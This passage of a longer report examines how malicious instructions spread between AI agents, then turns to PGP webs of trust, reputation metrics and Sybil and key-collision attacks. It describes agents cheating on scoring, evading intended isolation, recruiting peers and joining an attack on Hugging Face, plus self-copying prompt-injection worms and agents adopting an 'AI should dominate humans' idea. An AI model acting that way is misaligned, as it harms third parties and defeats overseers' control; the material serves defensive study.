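| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 37% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 73% | 90–100% |
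| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 71% | 90–100% |

In the large networks, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Transmission was again uneven, with the top fifth of infected assistants causing 69% of it and more than half infecting nobody. With every model, assistants took up the goal from most of the infected documents they read, so the main limit on the spread was how often they came across one.

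These results depend on a web service that the attacker runs. Infected assistants send their documents to it, and it returns them with a clean copy of the attack inside. The researchers chose this design because the text degraded at each hop without it. They argue that the assistant still does the replicating, because it has to remember the goal, write it into a draft and decide to call the service. That's fair, but the table describes assistants that are allowed to send files to unknown addresses, which is OpenClaw's default.

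Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Mind Viruses*. They used an automated search to develop texts that persuade agents to adopt an idea and recruit others to it, then introduced these texts into a team of six coding agents. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began planning software to translate whale sounds. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, but those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not.

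In experiments with chains of up to ten hops, where each agent lost its conversation history and kept only its files, the ideas often changed as they spread. A text about American dominance turned into one about the operating system the agents ran on. In some chains, the tendency to pass something on stayed just as strong after the original idea had faded. These changes would hinder an attacker who needs a particular account number to arrive intact.

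The two papers disagree less than they seem to about how well newer models resist. An instruction to run each document through a web service looks more like office routine than a manifesto does. *Share-Borne* also put much more work into attacking the models that resisted, using 4,002 development runs to produce an attack that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. It stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, by which point the attack reached a second assistant about a fifth of the time. Such resistance makes an attack more expensive to develop, but a patient attacker may still find one.

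Some related attacks spread through other things that agents share. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration attack that moves between AI coding assistants through code repositories. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) instead uses a language model to plan break-ins and copies itself onto the computers it enters, so it doesn't need to persuade any agent.

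### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another coordinated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later allowed two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

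OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each with its own task, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in an internal store of software packages that they all used, and one agent set up a message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first such use of the package store to May. OpenAI says boards appeared while it was training new research models, one of which later drove most of the activity behind the attack.

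The board let the agents divide up work and keep results after the agent that produced them stopped running. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled received work that traced back to it. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but teach the other agents something. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, although the group didn't find a general way to fool the test's scoring program in the period METR studied.

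The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, because the agents hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. Once one agent had found a weakness and another had confirmed it, hundreds dropped other projects to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but their recorded reasoning shows they expected it to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

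METR's figures are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine. They used AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### Recruitment and infection

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, explain such incidents as an epidemic. An agent occasionally misbehaves on its own, others adopt its strategy, and the group gets out of control if the strategy spreads faster than agents correct themselves or people isolate them. To test how readily agents adopt such a strategy, they gave four model set-ups 20 tasks. The models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal runs, but in 40% to 95% of runs that began with a record of prohibited work already under way. Direct requests for the same harmful result succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often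 than runs with such a record.

These rates probably overstate the influence of a peer's message. The models received the record as their own earlier work, with an instruction to continue, whereas a post on a board comes from someone else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a self-sustaining outbreak.

The July incident also differs from Morris II in ways that matter for defence. Morris II starts with an outsider's text, which the assistant copies even though its user wants something else. METR describes agents on OpenAI's message board recruiting one another to an aim that many already had, because they faced similar impossible tasks and the same scoring. Posts didn't need to contain a request to copy them, because they stayed where every later visitor could read them. A single post could reach hundreds of agents without being forwarded, so R = k × p describes the process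 badly.

For the same reason, the 90% figure doesn't estimate what share of ordinary agents would join an attack. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and many that did had gone looking for a way to cheat. Agents running the same model on similar tasks may also have reached the same idea without persuasion. But the recruiters show that persuasion played a part, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes.

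Signing each post would have changed little, because the posts came from genuine OpenAI agents. Removing the impossible tasks, watching for agents that discuss cheating, and closing the channel would have been more useful.

An outsider could exploit a message board that agents have set up, especially a public one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. If an outsider had posted a self-copying instruction there, the agents might well have mistaken it for a message from another agent.

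### Lowering k and p

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks and found that they offer few established countermeasures against threats such as self-copying prompts. Under the branching model, a countermeasure has to reduce the number of peers an infected agent reaches or the chance that each peer obeys the prompt and forwards it.

**Fewer links** reduce k. In the six-agent coding team, far fewer agents adopted an idea when the first infected agent could write to only one colleague instead of all five. The pump company's payment agent needs messages from the purchasing assistant but not from the search agent. Links can also exist by accident, as they did at OpenAI. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and confirmed that in one of them, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data by default. Turning off the receiving environment's network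 access blocked this and still let it run programs locally. Fewer links also mean less cooperation, which is often why a company runs several agents.

Separating memory keeps an infection from outlasting a conversation or reaching other agents through a shared store. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that restricts what an agent can reach, and it stopped the worm completely in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They also examined public configurations and found none that had switched on the controls that could break the cycle of infection.

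*Share-Borne* shows that private memory isn't enough to stop malicious instructions from spreading if documents still move between users. A program can check each new memory, before the assistant stores it, for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. Such a check caught every infected memory from the paper's main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. *Share-Borne* doesn't report how well the check works against text written to evade it.

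A company can also **limit forwarding**. Ordinary code could attach a counter to each item and refuse to pass it on after three hops. With R = 1.5, this limits an outbreak to about eight agents on average (1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375). The counter fails if the model can retype the text as a new item, which is another reason to have agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text. A list of approved web addresses would block the attacker's service in the *Share-Borne* attack.

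Filtering out suspicious words is less dependable. *Thought Virus* shows that one agent prompted with seemingly unrelated text can spread a slight bias through a network of six agents, and the agents' messages would contain little that a filter could recognise.

The easiest way to lower p may be a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short note about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. They had developed their self-spreading texts with an automated search, though, and an attacker could run the same kind of search against agents that have the warning. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four changes to the design of a six-agent system cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. If these rates were values of p, R for an agent with five peers would fall from 1.56 to 0.21. The rates include successful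 injections that the agent doesn't forward, so the true values of R would probably be lower in both cases.

Mixing models from different developers should also help, because text tuned to one model may fail on another. *Share-Borne* tuned its attack separately for each model and did not test a mixed network.

**Quarantine** means cutting off an infected agent before it has contacted all its peers. If the company isolates the agent after it has contacted three of its five peers, an R of 1.5 falls to 0.9. The company also has to find the copies of the malicious instructions that the agent has already written. In one *Share-Borne* run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Such a document could reinfect an assistant whose owner had wiped its memory. Since a few widely read documents cause most of the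 infections, it makes sense to check those first.

Quarantine also depends on someone deciding to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Eleven days later, the agents started the board they used against Hugging Face.

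## How a web of trust decides whom to believe

Cutting an agent's links slows the spread of malicious instructions, but somebody still has to decide which links to keep. Inside one company, an administrator can list the agents and their keys. The pump company and the search firm have no common administrator, so the purchasing assistant needs another way to find out which key belongs to the search firm. Phil Zimmermann had the same problem with email in the early 1990s. He designed his encryption program PGP so that users could vouch for one another's keys, and described the scheme in the 1992 manual for version 2.0.

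### The substituted key

Each PGP user has a pair of keys. She keeps the secret key, which decrypts her mail and makes her signatures, and publishes the public key, which others use to encrypt mail to her and check her signatures. The public key can be as widely known as she likes, but there is a danger that someone will replace it.

In an example from *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, a user wants to write to Alice and downloads her public key from an electronic bulletin board. Charlie has broken into the board and put his own key there under Alice's name. He can read the message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and send it on without the user or Alice noticing. He can also sign messages as Alice, because everyone will check her signatures against his key.

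An introducer can solve this problem. David knows Alice and has a good copy of her key, so he signs a statement that the key is hers. Anyone who has a good copy of David's key can check this statement, and Charlie can't forge it. Users still have to get David's key from somewhere safe, but that one key can then help them verify many others.

A certificate authority plays David's role for everybody. Users need only the authority's key, and the manual recommends this arrangement for large institutions under central control. Web browsers use it too. A typical browser comes with the certificates of more than a hundred authorities, and the assistant relied on one of these when it checked the search firm's TLS certificate. Few people choose their authorities, though, and if an authority certifies a false key, everyone who relies on it will accept that key. Zimmermann wanted users to pick their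 own introducers, who could be friends, colleagues or an authority.

### Genuine keys and careful introducers

PGP depends on separate judgements about whether a key belongs to the person it names and whether that person checks carefully before vouching for other people's keys. PGP can calculate whether a key belongs to the named person, but only after the user has specified how far to trust each introducer's checking. The manual for GnuPG, a free program that works with PGP's formats, uses "validity" for the first judgement and "trust" for the second, although the program itself uses "trust" for both.

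A user can mark the owner of a key as unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or fully trusted. The mark should reflect competence as well as honesty, since an honest person who signs whatever friends send her is a poor introducer. PGP keeps these marks private. When a user shares a key, PGP includes the signatures on it but not her mark for its owner.

Accepting a key therefore doesn't turn its owner into an introducer, and trust in PGP is less transitive than people often assume. The manual's author says he trusts a friend not to lie, and the friend trusts the President not to lie, but this gives the author no reason to trust the President. According to Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni, in *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG*, the shared file format also allows a stronger signature that recommends the key's owner as an introducer, but PGP's ordinary rule doesn't use it.

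Neither judgement covers how the owner behaves. *Volume I* tells readers they can safely sign a sociopath's key if they are sure the key is his.

A valid key would still help against the false bank details on the supplier's website. If the supplier signs its offers, including the account number, and the assistant knows the supplier's key, the assistant can check the number without relying on the search agent or the website, and a false number will fail the check.

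### PGP's rule on a small graph

By default, GnuPG accepts a key if the user has signed it, or if one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones have signed it. The introducers' keys must already be valid, and the chain of signatures from the user's key to the new one can have at most five steps.

The original rule was a little looser. Zimmermann (1992), in *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*, set the default at two marginally trusted introducers and allowed up to four introducers in a row, which is the same five steps. Users could change all these numbers, and a setting of zero ruled out introducers.

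Suppose the pump company has checked and signed the keys of its bank, its haulier and a toolmaker. All three have signed the search firm's key, and the search firm has signed the key of a bearing supplier. Nobody else has signed either key. Under the three-introducer rule, the result depends on whom the pump company trusts to vouch for others:

| Introducers the pump company trusts | Search firm's key | Supplier's key |
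|---|---|---|
| None | Not valid | Not valid |
| Bank and haulier, marginally | Not valid (one signature short) | Not valid |
| Bank, haulier and toolmaker, marginally | Valid | Not valid |
| The same three marginally, and the search firm fully | Valid | Valid |
| Bank marginally, and the search firm fully | Not valid | Not valid |

In the third row, the company knows which key is the search firm's but has no opinion of the firm as an introducer, so it disregards the firm's signature on the supplier's key. In the last row, it has a high opinion of the firm but doesn't know which key is the firm's, so the signature on the supplier's key might be an impostor's. The supplier's key is three steps from the company's own, well within the limit.

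The rule can also be written as a score. If C is the number of fully trusted introducers the user requires, M the number of marginally trusted ones, and c and m the numbers who have actually signed, then

L = c/C + m/M,

and the key is valid when L reaches 1. In the second row, L is 2/3.

This simple rule sometimes gives strange results. Jonczy and colleagues consider chains that pass through two introducers, one fully trusted and one marginally trusted. If the fully trusted introducer comes first, its signature makes the other's key valid, and three such chains are enough to validate the key at the end (two under the 1992 rule). If the marginally trusted introducer comes first, its signature alone is not enough to make the other's key valid, so even a thousand such chains would not validate the key at the end.

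One proposal replaces the trust levels with probabilities. In its example, a user wants to validate a key that she can reach by three routes, each through two introducers. The probability that an introducer is reliable is 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for F and 0.9 for G. The probability that both introducers on a route are reliable is therefore 0.05 for B and F, 0.09 for B and G, and 0.54 for C and G. After subtracting the overlaps, the chance that at least one route has only reliable introducers is 0.581.

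PGP's rule rejects this key outright. The key would also narrowly fail in the researchers' demonstration, which accepts keys only at 0.6 or above, although they present the two results as very different. The main advantage of their calculation is that a user can see how close the key came to being accepted. The calculation assumes that each introducer's reliability is independent of the others', and PGP's rule is safe only under much the same assumption.

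### When introducers make the same mistake

Suppose an attacker asks three marginally trusted introducers to sign a false key, and each of them wrongly signs one false key in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three sign is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 0.1, and the second and third signatures add nothing.

In most real cases, introducers' mistakes are only partly independent, and even a small shared weakness can make it much more likely that all three are wrong together. Suppose a fifth of each introducer's mistakes come from a common cause that affects all three, and the rest are independent. The common cause contributes 0.02 to the probability that all three are wrong, and the total is about 0.0205. That is about twenty times the probability if all mistakes were independent, even though each introducer makes mistakes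 as often as before.

The 0.001 also assumes that the attacker has only three introducers to try. If the user has marked ten people as marginally trusted, the attacker can approach all ten and needs only three of them to make a mistake. Even if their mistakes are independent, his chance of success is then about 7%. A user who adds introducers to make more keys valid should probably also require more signatures per key.

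Human introducers make the same mistakes when they look at the same evidence, such as a forged passport at a meeting or a hacked web page. Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so if three companies use them to decide which keys to sign, a forged document that convinces one agent may well convince the others. The agents won't agree every time, because they have different instructions and tools and a model's output varies from run to run. But under PGP's rule, the three companies' signatures count separately even though their agents share a model.

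A signature also doesn't show how the introducer checked who owns the key. If it did, a user could require three different kinds of evidence, such as a telephone call, a trade register and a meeting in person. This would add more independence than a fourth signature based on the same web page as the others.

In the most extreme case, the three introducers are really one person. In the mailing-list discussion *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) asked whether he could give marginal trust to every key in the world and require n signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive n people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor answered that one person can hold many keys. PGP cannot detect this, and some of the best-known attacks on webs of trust rely on such false identities.

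### EigenTrust

PGP's rule lets one user judge one key. Other methods use the whole graph to score every participant at once, and these scores are usually meant to measure behaviour, which PGP does not measure.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed theirs for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with fake or damaged files. Each peer (here another user's computer) keeps count of its good and bad downloads from every other peer. If sᵢⱼ is the number of good downloads that i has had from j minus the number of bad ones, then i's local trust in j is

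cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0).

Each peer has one unit of trust to divide among the others, so a malicious peer can't inflate a friend's score by reporting a million good downloads. One drawback is that a peer with a bad record and a peer nobody has dealt with both get zero.

The method then weights each peer's opinions by that peer's own score. This is circular, so it repeats the calculation until the scores settle:

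new tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ.

Here t₁ to tₙ are the current scores. The values pᵢ, which add up to 1, describe the starting point, a small set of pre-trusted peers such as the network's designers. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total that goes straight back to these peers in each round.

In an example network of four peers, A is pre-trusted and a = 0.2. A has had eight good and two bad downloads from B, a net of 6, and two good ones from C, a net of 2. It has had one good and four bad from D, a net of −3, which counts as zero. A gives B 0.75 of its trust and C 0.25. B divides its trust equally between A and C. C and D are working together. C has sent the others good files to win their trust, and now gives all its trust to D, which gives all of its trust to C.

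| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Final | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

C's score in the second round, for example, is 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 1 × 0) = 0.28.

The two colluders end up with 58% of the trust, and D, which sends out bad files, has nearly as much as A. The colluders pass trust back and forth, which multiplies whatever they receive from honest peers by 1/a, or five in this case. With a = 0.5, their share would be 24%. With a = 0, they would eventually collect all the trust, because it would flow in and never leave. But a higher a also makes the scores reflect the designers' choice of peers more and the peers' experience less.

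Kamvar and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of peers belonged to a malicious group. The result in the four-peer example is much less favourable because the honest peers give C a large part of their trust. If they gave it none, C and D would both score zero, however highly they rated each other. Colluders need some trust from honest peers, so the method works well when that trust is hard to get.

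The scores also depend on the pre-trusted peers being honest. The researchers advise choosing very few of them and leave the best way of choosing to later work. A peer could cheat more simply by lying about its own score, so they have several other peers calculate the score and take a majority vote.

### Flow-based metrics

Raph Levien took a different approach for Advogato, a website for free software developers that opened in 1999. Members certified one another, and his method used those certifications to determine whom to accept as a genuine member of the community, starting from a small seed of accounts that the administrators trusted.

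The method treats trust as a flow through the network. Every account has a capacity, which is largest at the seed and shrinks with each step away from it. An account uses one unit of flow to be accepted and can pass the rest on to accounts it has certified. The program finds the largest total flow and accepts every account that gets its unit.

Suppose the seed is a single account with a capacity of 10. It uses one unit and passes three to each of the three members it has certified. Each of them uses one and can pass on two. If one of the three carelessly certifies an attacker, only two units can reach the attacker and all the accounts he certifies in turn, so at most two of them get in. He gains nothing by creating a thousand more. In general, the number of bad accounts the method accepts can't exceed the sum of

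capacity − 1

over the honest members who have certified a bad account.

EigenTrust sets no such limit on numbers. C and D could raise their total score by passing trust to each other, whereas in the flow method each unit of flow can be used only once. However, the flow method can leave out honest people, such as a newcomer whose only certificate comes from a member who is far from the seed and has no spare capacity. Mistakes near the seed also do more harm, because accounts there have the most capacity to pass on.

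| Method | Starting point of trust | What participants contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP's rule | The user's own key and the introducers she chooses | Signatures on keys | Which keys are valid for that user |
| EigenTrust | Pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers | Records of good and bad downloads | One score per peer, the same for everyone |
| Advogato's metric | Seed accounts chosen by the administrators | Certificates for other members | A list of accepted accounts |

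All three require an initial choice of whom to trust. In PGP, each user makes that choice alone. In the other two, one choice covers the whole network, which is less work for users but brings back part of the central authority that Zimmermann wanted to avoid.

### Independence and its price

The case for a web of trust is strongest where no authority is acceptable to everyone. The pump company and a supplier abroad may not trust the same institutions, but they may have a bank or a customer in common. A web of trust also has no single key whose theft would expose every user. If the toolmaker starts signing false keys, only those who chose it as an introducer are at risk, and the three-signature rule gives even them some protection. A user gives up this protection by trusting an introducer fully. If the pump company fully trusts its bank, one false signature from the bank is enough to deceive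 it.

This independence is hardest on newcomers. Nobody has signed a new user's key, so strangers' software won't accept it, and her own signatures are of little use to others. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* recommends starting with one or two people and signing each other's keys. Many users later met at key-signing parties to compare identity documents and keys, but these were little help to people who lived far from other users. The largest group of keys in which signatures connect every key to every other grew from about 18,000 in 2003 to only about 62,000 at the beginning of 2018, after the system had been running for a quarter of a century, and then began to shrink.

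Users still have work to do after they join. According to *Volume I*, people should sign a key only if they know firsthand whose it is, for example because they have read it over the telephone to an owner whose voice they recognise. Users also have to judge how carefully each introducer checks keys. They can save work by accepting long chains or single signatures, but GnuPG's manual states that several short chains give much stronger assurance. Agents could check keys far faster than people, but they would probably rely on documents and web pages, which are easier to forge than a familiar voice.

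Revoking a key may be the hardest part. If a thief copies the bank's secret key, the bank can issue a signed notice that withdraws it. When the pump company's software receives this notice, it stops counting the bank's signature. The search firm's key then has only two marginal signatures and is no longer valid, so the supplier's key, which depends on it, becomes invalid too. But there is no central list of withdrawn keys, so a company that hasn't received the notice will go on accepting whatever the thief signs. *Volume I* advises spreading the word and adds "good luck" in brackets. Key servers, which store public keys for anyone to download, can distribute these notices, but attackers have found ways to abuse the servers.

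An owner who has lost her secret key can't sign a notice revoking it. Later versions of PGP reduced this problem by letting owners set expiry dates and name someone else who could revoke the key for them.

Even a notice that reaches everyone leaves doubt about older signatures. The date on a signature comes from the signer's own computer, and Zimmermann warned in 1992 that a dishonest user could change the clock. A thief could therefore date a false signature to before the theft, when the key was still good. Zimmermann suggested a notary that adds a reliable date to each signature and records it in a public log. He thought any trusted introducer could do this, so it wouldn't necessarily require a central authority.

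## How webs of trust have been attacked

PGP's rule counts the signatures on a key. The count is reliable only if the signers are different people who check before they sign, and if the user is looking at the right key and learns when a key has been revoked. Attackers and researchers have targeted each condition, and rarely needed to break any cryptography.

### One party with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many false identities to gain influence. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, gave the attack its name and argued that a network without a central authority can't prevent it. He assumes that participants know one another only through messages and that anyone can create an identity by generating a key pair. To find out whether two keys belong to two parties, a participant can only set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the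 same time. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network admits can pass as ρ participants. If a phone is powerful enough to join, a machine with the power of 100 phones can join 100 times.
- If a participant tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of them, because he reuses the same machine for each test.
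- If participants accept anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, q attackers working together can bring in as many false identities as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has the resources to pose as q participants.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of q. With 300 honest participants and q = 3, he gets 100 identities.

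Douceur slightly overstates PGP's weakness when he mentions its web of trust as the kind of vouching that a Sybil attack undermines. His third result applies when every accepted identity may vouch for others, but each PGP user chooses her own introducers. A thousand false keys that sign one another have no effect on her until she marks some of them as introducers. The result does apply to Jägenstedt's idea of giving marginal trust to every key in the world.

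A central authority solves the problem only if it can tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to do this. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Which reputation scores can resist false identities

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no useful symmetric formula for reputation can resist a Sybil attack, in which an attacker creates false identities. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and treats all participants alike. Suppose a network has 200 members and the most trusted one is a bank. The attacker creates 200 identities and links them to one another exactly as the real members are linked. The copy of the bank occupies the same position in its half of the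 graph as the real bank does in the other half, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score.

This proof doesn't apply to a formula that measures trust from a particular starting point, because the attacker can't copy his victim's position. EigenTrust has such a starting point, but two colluders can still multiply their trust by passing it back and forth, and one attacker could control both.

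Cheng and Friedman found that some formulas based on paths from the starting point are harder to exploit with extra identities. If a member's score is the largest flow of trust that can reach him, as in Advogato's method, an attacker can't raise his score by adding identities, but he may still improve his rank by cutting off trust that used to flow through him to a rival. If the score depends only on the best single path, he can't improve his rank either. The drawback of that formula is that one bad introducer on the best path is enough to mislead an ordinary user.

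### The value of one attack edge

An attack edge is a trust link from an honest participant to an identity the attacker controls. Creating false identities takes almost no effort, but each attack edge requires the attacker to deceive somebody, so a good defence makes the attacker's gains depend on the number of attack edges rather than the number of identities.

Suppose a trade network has 10,000 honest firms, each linked to about ten others, for a total of about 50,000 links. An attacker creates 1,000 false firms, all linked to one another, and persuades one honest firm to link to one of them. The pump company wants to ask a few members about a supplier. If it picks them at random from the membership list of 11,000, on average about 9% will be false firms.

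It could instead take a random walk. Its software starts at the company's own entry, follows a random link, follows another from there, and asks whichever firm it reaches after 20 steps. Every link can be walked in two directions, so there are about 100,000 possible steps among the honest firms and only one that leads over the attack edge to the attacker. For a typical starting point, the chance of ending up among the false firms is at most about

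steps × attack edges / (2 × honest links) = 20 × 1 / 100,000 = 0.02%.

| False firms | Attack edges | False firms among names picked from the list | Walks that end at a false firm (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 2% |

Creating 9,000 more false firms doesn't help the attacker against the walk, but deceiving 99 more firms makes him a hundred times as likely to succeed.

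Haifeng Yu and colleagues used this idea in two systems, SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), which decide whether a user should accept a stranger. In SybilGuard, the user and the stranger each trace routes through the network, and the user accepts the stranger if enough of their routes cross. Each member fixes in advance which outgoing link a route takes after arriving over a given link, so routes that arrive over the same link follow the same path from then on. The routes of a thousand false identities therefore merge if they all enter the network over one attack edge. With g attack edges and routes of w steps, SybilGuard accepts at most about g × w false identities, however many the attacker creates.

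SybilGuard's routes have to be long for two of them to have a good chance of crossing, and in a simulated network of a million members it accepted nearly 2,000 false identities per attack edge. At that rate, all thousand in the example could have got in. SybilLimit reduced the number to about ten per attack edge by using many short routes instead of a few long ones, and its bound on that number grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

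These bounds hold only if honest members are so well connected that a short walk can reach almost any of them. If one country's honest firms have few links to the rest of the network, they look much like a cluster of false identities. The bounds also depend on where the walk starts. If the pump company has ten honest links and one to the attacker, one walk in eleven crosses to him on the first step.

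The attack edges must also be few, and this is probably the weakest assumption. In 2011, Zhi Yang and colleagues studied false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had befriended ordinary users, who accepted many of their requests, rather than forming tight groups of their own. Requiring closer acquaintance for a link would keep such accounts out, but measurements by Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues in 2010 suggested that networks built this way also tend to need longer walks, which weakens the guarantee.

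### A card from the Transnational Republic

People can avoid Douceur's problem by meeting in person, because his model leaves out physical contact. Developers at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, sign one another's PGP keys at conferences after looking at passports. The project uses those signatures to help decide whose software to accept.

*What defines an identity?* (Wolf, 2014) describes such an event in Finland in 2005. More than 200 people stood in a long loop, and each showed an identity document to all the others. The checks took over two hours, or roughly half a minute per person. By the end, nobody was really looking at the documents, and everyone relied on somebody else to report a problem.

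Martin Krafft tested the practice at the next conference, in Mexico in May 2006. Partway through the signing session, he started showing a card from the "Transnational Republic" instead of his official one. The republic isn't a state, although Krafft says it checks an official document before issuing a card. Up to 120 of the people on the event's list would have seen the card, depending on who was present. According to Krafft (2006), only about 10% noticed that it was unofficial and asked about it, and he had got much the same result at two earlier events.

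The developer Manoj Srivastava publicly denounced the test, and a long argument followed on Debian's mailing lists. Krafft pointed out that the card carried his real name, so nobody had signed a false identity. Many of the signers had also known him for years and didn't need a document. Krafft's 10% figure counts only people who spoke up, and another developer wrote that he noted keys he wouldn't sign and told nobody. We therefore don't know how many people would have signed a stranger's key based on such a card.

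Even so, the result is bad for a rule that counts signatures. If nine in ten introducers accept a weak document, three introducers will all accept it 73% of the time (0.9³), even if they decide independently. A key could collect dozens of signatures at the event based on one poor piece of evidence.

Krafft wrote that no one had yet revoked a signature on his key, but Debian's developers made a lasting change to how they met. Wolf says that after a couple of years they replaced the mass event with a format that had more conversation, and Debian's *Keysigning @ DebConf16* announces signings in small groups. Wolf now signs only the keys of people he knows, some of them only by a pseudonym. This is slower, but a stranger can't exploit it with a good forgery. Debian still lets each signer decide what evidence is convincing, so two signatures may reflect very different checks.

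### Copied key IDs

Careful signing doesn't help someone who downloads the wrong key. PGP identifies each key by a fingerprint, a 160-bit hash of the public key, usually written as 40 hexadecimal digits. People found this too long to read out or print, so for years programs and manuals used only the last eight digits, called the 32-bit key ID.

There are only about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit IDs, so an attacker can keep generating keys until one has the ID he wants. In 2014, Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson did this for every key in the web's largest connected group. *Evil 32*, their page about the project, puts the time at four seconds per key on one graphics card. At that rate, a single card could match the IDs of 50,000 keys in a little over two days.

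The copies carried the real owners' names and signed one another in the same pattern as the originals. Klafter and Swanson state in *Check Your Fingerprints* that signatures and key sizes also matched. They had more or less built the duplicate network from Cheng and Friedman's proof. Someone who looked up a developer's key by its short ID could find a false key with the right name and ID, and with signatures that appeared to come from all the right colleagues but were made with other false keys.

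PGP's rule would have rejected these copies, since none of the user's chosen introducers had signed them. But many people never applied the rule. They typed a short ID, and GnuPG imported whatever the key server returned, including both keys if two shared that ID. Klafter and Swanson call the web of trust a great mechanism that people often don't use because it is complicated.

They published the copies as a warning, and someone else uploaded them to the public key servers. By the summer of 2016, developers were finding false keys in their own names. *Fake Linus Torvalds' Key Found in the Wild, No More Short-IDs* (2016), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, reported copies of keys belonging to Torvalds, who created Linux, and other kernel developers. The Register (2016) printed the real and false fingerprints. Both fingerprints for Torvalds end in 0041 1886, but the real one starts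 with ABAF and the false one with 0F6A. Swanson still had the means to revoke the copies and did so. That remedy wouldn't exist if an attacker had made the copies himself. None of these accounts reports that anyone used the copies to deceive people.

Newer versions of GnuPG include a patch, and the usual advice is to compare the full fingerprint. *stop it with those short pgp key ids* (Wolf, 2016) cites Daniel Kahn Gillmor's argument that people are also bad at comparing 40 digits, and that software should do the comparison and show either the whole fingerprint or nothing. An agent has no reason to use a short ID if ordinary code, rather than the model, compares the fingerprints.

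### A signature that fits two keys

One attack broke the cryptography underlying the web of trust. When an introducer signs a key, the program first reduces the key and its owner's name to a short hash, and the signature covers only this hash. If an attacker can make two keys with the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other.

Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), did this with SHA-1, a hash function from 1995 that many programs still accepted. Suppose Charlie wants to pose as Alice. He prepares one key under her name and another under his own, and adds a picture to his own. The picture file has room for data that doesn't show, which he needs to make the hashes match. If P and P′ are the beginnings of the two texts, he searches for additions M and M′ such that

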